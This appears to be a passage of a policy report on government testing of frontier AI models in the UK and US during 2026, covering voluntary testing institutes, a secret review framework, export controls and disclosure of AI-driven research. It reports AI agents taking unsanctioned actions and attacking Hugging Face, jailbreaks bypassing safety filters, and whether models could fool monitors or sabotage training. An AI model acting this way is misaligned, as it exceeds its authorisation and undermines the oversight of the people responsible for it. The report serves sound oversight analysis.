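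The Next Web points out that the companies can withdraw at any time and that CAISI cannot delay or block a release. In its view, the companies cooperate partly to prevent legislation that would make testing compulsory. That may well be why they signed, but the tests are no less informative while the agreements last. The larger gap is that the five companies did not include Meta, whose models would have reached the public without any such agreement.

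### What the testing has revealed

In June 2026, researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are a better measure of persuasion than a questionnaire, because people who only want to please a researcher may say they have changed their minds but are less likely to give money.

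An earlier study by several of the same researchers, published in *Science* in December 2025, helps explain how models persuade. Nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, a larger effect than tailoring the arguments to each person. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A developer has little commercial reason to pay for such a large study of how its product can mislead voters.

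In late July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, AISI ran cyber tests on agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs over four days, so at least 103 runs had none. Some agents reached real systems, but AISI found no resulting harm. The agents had internet access, credentials and reduced safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence of how they would behave for an ordinary customer. But the tests do show that the problem was not confined to one company's models or test environment, and that government testers can also lose control of an agent.

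CAISI's best-known public evaluation was of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents based on leading American models. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

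Anyone could have downloaded DeepSeek's weights and run these tests, and the persuasion studies did not require early access to unreleased models either. Much of what the public has learned from the institutes came from their skill and money rather than special access. The results of pre-release tests mostly go to the developer and officials, though exceptions include the two institutes' joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, published in late 2024.

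### Weaknesses that developers fixed

Private results can still be useful because the developer can act on them. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. By combining them, an attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

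The gaps in safety filters that Charnock and colleagues describe also led to repairs. After testers found a general way around one set of filters, Anthropic redesigned that part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release.

These cases are good evidence for voluntary access, since a written report to a regulator would not have fixed the flaws in a day. But the companies already wanted to fix them. A harder case would arise if the testers thought a model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in their AI safety inquiry, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action in that situation.

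### Access that depends on consent

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

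*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration reversed its request in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the restoration of access. That is short for a diplomatic dispute but could be longer than outsiders get to test a model before release.

The request was partly sensible, because it is reasonable to repair American networks before more people get a model that can find flaws in them. But the UK had no say in the decision, and its institute had no rule it could enforce. The White House was also not the only obstacle. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

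Ministers have treated the companies' goodwill as a strength. In a June 2026 exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government answered that developers respect AISI and that this "is why it has early access". If so, AISI has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. METR admitted that it faced similar pressure when it investigated OpenAI by invitation.

### Short tests and unseen models

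Testers often get little time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. The two institutes cautioned in their joint 2024 reports that their testing time and resources were limited. A short test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but testers who find none may have needed more time.

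Internal deployment is harder for the institutes to see. When a company plans a release, there is a date by which testers need the model, but there is no such date for a model the company never means to release, such as the OpenAI prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. CAISI has tested some unreleased models. But even from a thorough test of an internal model, officials would not learn which systems the company lets it change or how often a person checks its work. Some proposals would therefore place evaluators inside the companies. The committee of MPs listed weak controls on internal deployment among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

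The institutes also depend on developers for access to what they study. They need computing time on the companies' models, versions without safeguards, and an honest statement of which version they have received. Free access can be valuable. HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new British biosecurity laboratory, separate from AISI, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government is putting £100 million into the laboratory. A public body that receives that much from its suppliers might hesitate to criticise them.

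AISI is more independent in its software. It built Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that other governments' institutes, including the American one, use it. A tester who controls the software can check how it scores an answer, though the company still controls the model.

### Staff who come from the companies they test

Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer. The UK's AI Security Institute has listed among its leaders Jade Leung, who previously led OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also move the other way, as Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, did when she joined Anthropic in 2025.

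Such moves raise the risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, even if nobody is corrupt. A tester who hopes to work for a developer may soften a finding, and one who used to work for a developer may share its view of which risks are serious. There is no public evidence that either has changed a result at these institutes, but most results are confidential, so outsiders would have trouble finding any.

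Former employees also make better testers. Someone who has trained models at OpenAI knows which internal records exist and which explanations sound wrong. A ban on hiring them would leave the institutes with staff whom the companies could more easily mislead. It makes more sense to require recruits to sell their shares, bar them temporarily from testing their former employer's models, and make them wait before going back. Each rule would put off some candidates, which is a reason to raise pay too. AISI also recruits from elsewhere. Its former interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ.

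Suspicion of former employees can also do damage. The Next Web reports that the White House chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI and pushed him out after four days. The reported reason was his connection to Anthropic, which the administration was fighting. Burns had already left the company and given up valuable stock, as an ethics rule would demand, and had moved across the country.

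### Changes of mission

Neither institute's purpose is fixed by law, so each government can change it. When the UK renamed its institute in 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. The US went further when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to evaluate foreign AI systems as well as American ones, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

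That gives CAISI two jobs that can conflict. If it found a serious fault in an American model, publishing the finding would help foreign regulators make their case. Its DeepSeek evaluation posed no such conflict because the faults it found were in a Chinese competitor's model. The results may be sound, but CAISI has more reason to publish them than similar findings about an American model.

A narrower mission can still cover the most dangerous abilities. Security work has continued in both countries under governments with very different politics, and it may be easier to fund. But a model that gives worse medical advice to some patients than to others would now fall outside the stated focus of both institutes.

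### Getting findings to people who can act

On November 29, 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing use of AI to build new models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The institute also told him there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems. Burnham repeated its conclusions to a parliamentary committee the next day, and his office published the letter.

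California's emergency office has no comparable route from a technical finding to a head of government. But the letter led only to a speech and a diplomatic plan, because no British law let Burnham restrict a model. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) covers a report in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, considers AISI world-class but disconnected from regulatory action. The government disputes this, and one of its witnesses told a UK Parliament committee that AISI often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Those conversations help, but Ofcom's powers mostly concern online services, not the development of frontier models.

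Parliament has had trouble finding out what the institute does. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, the minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed since July. Keeping a model's flaws secret until they are fixed protects the public, but it is much less clear whom the government protects by hiding which companies took part.

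### Would a legal right of access help?

Asked in July 2025 about giving AISI statutory powers, the British government said existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later, AI minister Kanishka Narayan still defended voluntary testing but would not rule out a law, eWeek reported. The committee of MPs now wants the gap in access powers closed. The Ada Lovelace Institute goes further, calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm.

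A British law would not have fully solved the problem of September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to choose between a British legal duty and a request from their own government, and they could have avoided this by delaying their British releases. The committee acknowledges that firms based in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. An American law would reach more of the companies directly, and could cover their internal models if Congress wrote it that way.

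Compulsion might also reduce the help the institutes now get. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't as easily require its engineers to explain an odd result over the phone. California's subpoena to OpenAI suggests that a reluctant company can supply very little. This is a good reason to keep the voluntary arrangements, but the case against also having a legal power in reserve is weak, because developers that already cooperate would notice little change and the law would matter when one of them stopped.

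The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes giving the power to a separate regulator, which would let AISI remain a scientific partner. The companies might then be more guarded with AISI because its findings could reach the regulator, though they already know that AISI can write to the prime minister.

Money is the simpler problem. Raising the salaries of 100 technical staff by £100,000 each would cost about £10 million a year before taxes and pensions, a twelfth of the extra funding the Treasury announced. This would narrow the gap with developers' pay, though not close it. Governments could also buy their own computing time instead of accepting credits, or charge every large developer a compulsory fee. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already runs on fees from the firms it regulates. Unlike a client of a bond-rating agency, a developer paying such a fee could not switch to a more lenient tester.

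Even if the institutes had a fixed budget, a minister could change their mission or suppress a result. To prevent this, they would need a purpose set in law and the right to publish their findings after removing any dangerous details.

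## The 2026 US framework for secret government review

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let national security agencies test their strongest models before release. Within four weeks, before the agencies had finished writing the rules, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a launch. The agencies finished the rules in August, and the White House kept them private.

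### What the order set up

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump's order as published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. The first was to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The second was to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials select "trusted partners" who will receive the model early.

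The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It differs from Biden's 2023 order in almost every way.

| | Biden's order (2023) | Trump's order (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Which models | More than 10^26 operations of training compute | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| What officials receive | Written answers about training, security and test results | Access to the model |
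| When | From the planning of the training run | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Statute relied on | Defense Production Act | None named |

Officials with access to a model can run their own tests instead of relying on the company's answers, which is an improvement. But the tests cover only hacking, and participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that officials could also miss risks if they define covered models too narrowly or have too little time. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who will pay for some of the work.

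Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day review period ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, though news reports often described it as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have exclusive access, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days or never get the model.

This timing would have worked well for Claude Mythos. If Anthropic's security partners received it on March 17, three weeks before the April 7 announcement, a full 30 days of government access would have started on February 15, nine days before Anthropic's own staff could use the model. But as with CAISI's voluntary tests, a model that stays inside the company has no release date to count back from.

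An earlier draft of the framework allowed 90 days for review. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected that draft because he was concerned about innovation, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong filters against hacking and gave the less restricted Mythos only to selected security partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that immediately barred foreign nationals from using either one. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched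 both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence. This reversed the usual information asymmetry, since the government was withholding information about a model from its developer.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's filters and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that this was routine defensive work and that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says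 Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the full evidence, because even if the demonstration was harmless, the same method might have unlocked something worse.

Testing before release had not kept officials from being surprised. Anthropic says the US government helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but the government acted on a weakness that researchers at another company had found.

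Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on June 30 it removed the restrictions on both models. Fable returned to customers on July 1. Accounts give the length of the shutdown as 18 or 19 days, depending on whether they count to June 30 or July 1.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious ways to bypass them, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how Anthropic had addressed the department's concern about foreign users. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the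 controls.

### Is using a chatbot an export?

The legal basis for the controls was weak. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially impose an export licence requirement on a single company. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. This makes sense when an engineer reads secret source code, but someone who uses Fable only sends questions and gets answers, without seeing the model's weights or code. The letter also applied to foreigners from every country, although it cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China.

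Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model by training their own on its answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail, because the department has previously treated the mere possibility of access to technology as outside the rules. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any ruling that could have guided the next case.

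### The release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

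OpenAI agreed reluctantly, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official rejected that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted". But a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that his office worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A developer that had just seen the government force a rival's models offline would reasonably treat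 a request as close to an order.

Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks but did not specify them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). If the changes fixed a dangerous flaw, disclosing them would have helped other developers look for it. If they were cosmetic, the public would have learned that the delay achieved little.

Testing a model can also miss warning signs in its developer's operations. During the preview, OpenAI received two of the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face attack, which began two days after the public release. Officials could have measured the hacking ability of Sol, the flagship version, precisely without learning of either warning, because both concerned OpenAI's own operations.

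### A framework that only participants can read

On August 3 the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The Next Web reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House discussed the finished version with companies the next day and had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, such as which models the framework covered.

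Everything known about the framework comes from leaks. People briefed on the August meetings told Axios that a covered model must be closed (the developer keeps the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art".

If that account is right, the framework leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. Most such models are less capable than the best closed ones, and the government can test them after release. But nobody can recall published weights, so an early review would be most valuable for an open model that reached the frontier.

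Even participants seem to have found the process unclear. In September, sources told Axios that they still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models or exactly which models were covered (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). The framework also had no standard for public incident reporting, several weeks after the Hugging Face attack had made the need for one obvious.

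### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was nevertheless considering whether to make the commitments binding.

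The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced what the companies had agreed to:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
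| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls should help ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Hugging Face attack is a good example of such access. The companies also have to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires audits.

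However, only the plan for the controls has to be announced. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on December 31 would have one month to find anything to report to the board committee. Since the companies choose the auditors and none of the deadlines is for publishing the findings, new information may go mainly to the companies' own directors.

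### The case for confidentiality and speed

A government has good reasons to keep its tests of AI models' hacking abilities secret. Attackers could use published tests to learn which abilities the NSA watches for, and a developer trying to avoid the "covered" label could train a model to score just below the threshold. Companies also share more with officials who can keep secrets, so the order requires protection for the intellectual property that companies hand over.

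Similar secrecy has applied to other technologies. The Congressional Research Service compares covered models to sensors and lasers, which have both civilian and military uses and have long been under government control. Critics accept part of the argument. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls security review before release "reasonable in principle". Altman told CNBC that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

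Speed is another argument for secret review. The Commerce Department followed the usual public comment process for its 2024 reporting rule and never finished the rule. In June 2026, it banned Mythos 5 and cleared it for selected users two weeks later. A Commerce spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had "worked diligently" in that time to protect both American leadership and security. If Fable's filters really were failing, months of consultation would have been too slow.

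This argument strongly supports secret tests and emergency powers, but it does little to justify withholding an unclassified framework. The agencies wrote the framework in 60 days, and publishing it would have added almost no time.

### Objections from left and right

Think tanks on the left and right have objected to the process. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology group, also calls it licensing and adds that "nobody knows what the requirements are", including the administration. Companies can't design models to meet unknown requirements. Before Trump signed the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, had warned that any regulatory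 choke point would become a political tool for whoever inherited it. The institute preferred the voluntary testing that CAISI already did.

Critics worry most about favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines the government granting the Republican National Committee early access to a model during an election while denying it to the Democrats, or delaying one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. No evidence of either has emerged. But the administration was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of the company's models when it banned Fable. The administration's allies deny that the lawsuit and the ban are connected.

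The government also restricted OpenAI, with which it was on much better terms, and this is some evidence that the ban was not simply revenge. Still, it sent OpenAI a request before launch, but gave Anthropic an order after launch and without warning. The difference may only reflect that Fable was already on sale. If the government published its criteria, outsiders could check whether it had applied the same standard to both companies.

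Smaller firms have a more immediate complaint about who gets access. Fortune (2026) reported in August that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which organisations were trusted partners. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had access, chosen by unpublished criteria. A partner can repair its software or build products with a new model while its competitors wait. Just Security notes that one law firm advised clients to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming partners. A large company can afford that advice more easily than the rural hospitals and community banks that Trump's order was supposed to help protect.

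Several senators wrote to the administration asking for critical information about the framework. By early July, technology companies and policy groups had raised similar concerns. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026), published that month, also described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies.

Foreign governments learned in June that the US government could cut their citizens off from a leading model overnight. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reports that leaders at that month's G7 summit discussed how to rely less on American companies, but recognised that they could not ignore the best models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) listed US allies among those uncertain about the framework. Britain had a practical reason to care, because in September the White House asked OpenAI and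 Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's testing institute.

### What officials learned and what the public learned

Officials know more about frontier models than they did before Mythos. They have tested models and safeguards before release, questioned the companies' engineers and obtained promises of early warnings. The public learned that the government had intervened, but much less about why.

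| Date in 2026 | What the public could see | What it was not told |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The evidence, until Anthropic described it on June 30 |
| June 26 | Selected organisations get Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 | How officials chose them |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts its controls | The standard Anthropic had to meet |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone | What changed during the review |
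| August 3 | The White House finishes its framework | What the framework contains |

The public may even have lost a source of information. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Those assessments were one of the few ways outsiders could compare a company's claims with an independent test.

Disclosing information only to officials can therefore narrow the information gap between companies and the government while creating one between the government and everyone else. Outsiders must now trust the government's account of its decision, if it gives one, as well as the developer's account of its model. Bank examiners also keep their ratings secret, but they apply public rules and have to explain costly failures afterwards. The AI reviewers have no comparable duty that the public knows of.

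### Proposed safeguards

De Mooy would keep the tests classified and publish the criteria for review. Export controls already work this way. For decades the government has published the technical limits above which a product needs a licence, such as the strength of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. An AI equivalent could name the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review. Developers might try to stay just below the published limits, so De Mooy would let officials update the criteria and examine changes made after training.

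De Mooy also wants a fixed time limit on reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This would prevent officials from blocking a model by never reaching a decision. It would also let dangerous models onto the market if the testers fell behind, so the time limit would work only with enough staff. The Brennan Center notes that CISA, one of the agencies responsible for testing, has lost a third of its employees under Trump.

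A developer that disagreed with a decision would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. Each year the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It would also send Congress an unclassified summary and tell the public promptly when it restricted a model. None of this information would help an attacker, and developers' customers usually notice a restriction anyway.

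Congress could receive more information than the public does, since some of its committees already handle classified material. De Mooy cites a proposed AI Incident Reporting Act that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Anthropic took a similar position the day it lost Fable, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

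Court review would have to be fast to be useful. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, a long time for a company to have its best product off the market, and they ended when the lawsuit was a week old. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so secrecy need not prevent a hearing. A congressional override would be harder to use, because Congress generally has to pass a law to reverse an executive decision, and the president can veto that law. A restriction that expired after a few weeks unless Congress or a court extended it would put the burden on the government instead.

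## Proposals to let government see how AI builds AI

The 2026 framework lets officials test how well a new model can hack, but it does not show them how much of the work on the next model is already being done by AI. To learn that, they would need to know which tasks a company's staff give to AI agents and how the staff check the results, which no test of a model can reveal.

AI R&D automation happens inside companies, where customers and most outside researchers can't see it. It also changes continuously. A company could double its agents' computing budget and let them start training runs in the same week, without releasing anything or naming a new model.

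Officials have a strong reason to want to see how developers use AI to build AI, because it may determine how quickly later models improve. If automation doubles the speed of progress, a capability that officials expect in two years will arrive in one. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems building better AI systems, which could then build even better ones.

Outsiders can partly measure how well AI can help build AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and found that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure, but they did not test internal models.

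### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, is an example of what a company may disclose when no law requires it. The report covers how much OpenAI's researchers use agents, how they divide their time, and how much code and how many experiments they produce. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help:

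| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that some used up to $23,000 and that OpenAI still described humans as "central to AI development".

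The time bands are based on estimates of how long each task would take a person. If those estimates are too high, one-hour tasks end up in the two-to-four-hour band and raise its success rate.

The mix of tasks also affects the overall success rate. If monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks in March and three-fifths in October, with serving code making up the rest, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 57% at the success rates above, even if the agents had not improved. Researchers may equally have begun giving the agents harder work, in which case the published figures understate the improvement.

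An official could not tell from the completion rates what share of OpenAI's research consists of tasks like these, how much sooner the next model will arrive, or whether anyone checked the agents' work before it went into a training run.

Internal data can correct overestimates of what AI can do as well as underestimates. Some forecasters use benchmark scores to estimate the length of task that AI can handle. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such estimates with the companies' own data, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Part of the gap may come from comparing tidy benchmark tasks with messy everyday ones, but an official with only the benchmarks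 would not have known about the gap.

A common method would make such figures easier to compare. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a new way to track research automation. It is named after O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. If every company reported on the same list of research tasks, a change in the mix of tasks could no longer be mistaken for progress.

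OpenAI can also stop publishing at any time. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company had released an earlier account in September, the same weekend its chief scientist called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR examined the same question at Anthropic, with much more access than the public has. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

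Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

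The estimate depends heavily on method. Anthropic's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Readers cannot settle the matter themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations,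 so a government office that obtained it would need specialists to interpret it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the August report that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review became public on November 5, nearly four months after July 15.

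### A list of what companies should disclose

Charnock and colleagues set out what a regular report on internal models should contain. The reports would cover any model that does "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if the public can use the same model. If they covered only models the public can't use, a company that automated its research with a model it also sells would not have to report on that model.

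| Heading | Examples of what a company would disclose | Main drawback for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and their scores on tests of research ability | Reveals strategy to rivals |
| Usage | Which tasks models do, how long they run unsteered, and how much of their work people review | Reveals working methods and invites criticism |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors models, and whether it has tried to make them fool the monitors | Shows attackers, or the models themselves, what to evade |
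| Governance | Which uses it prohibits, who has access, and what it will do about worrying behaviour | Exposes weak internal rules |

The most useful figure may be the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. If it fell from 90% to 40% in a year, an official could infer that people were losing the ability to catch a model's mistakes or sabotage before they affected the next model. But a company could count a quick click on "approve" as a review. An employee who approves 200 changes in an eight-hour day spends, on average, less than two and a half minutes on each. Inspectors could check by sampling the company's records, which show who approved each change and when. They could also plant harmless errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

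Another item is the share of the company's internal AI use that goes to internal models instead of public ones. A rising share suggests that the company has a better model than the ones it sells. Charnock and colleagues would let companies measure this share in computing operations, chip-hours or tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). If an internal model handles 20% of the tokens but needs five times as much computing per token as the public one, it uses 56% of the computing, and a company that wanted to avoid attention would report the 20%. The proposed figure is also an average over the month before publication, so a company could schedule its heaviest use of internal models for other months. Officials could fix the unit and check the figure against logs of what each chip was doing.

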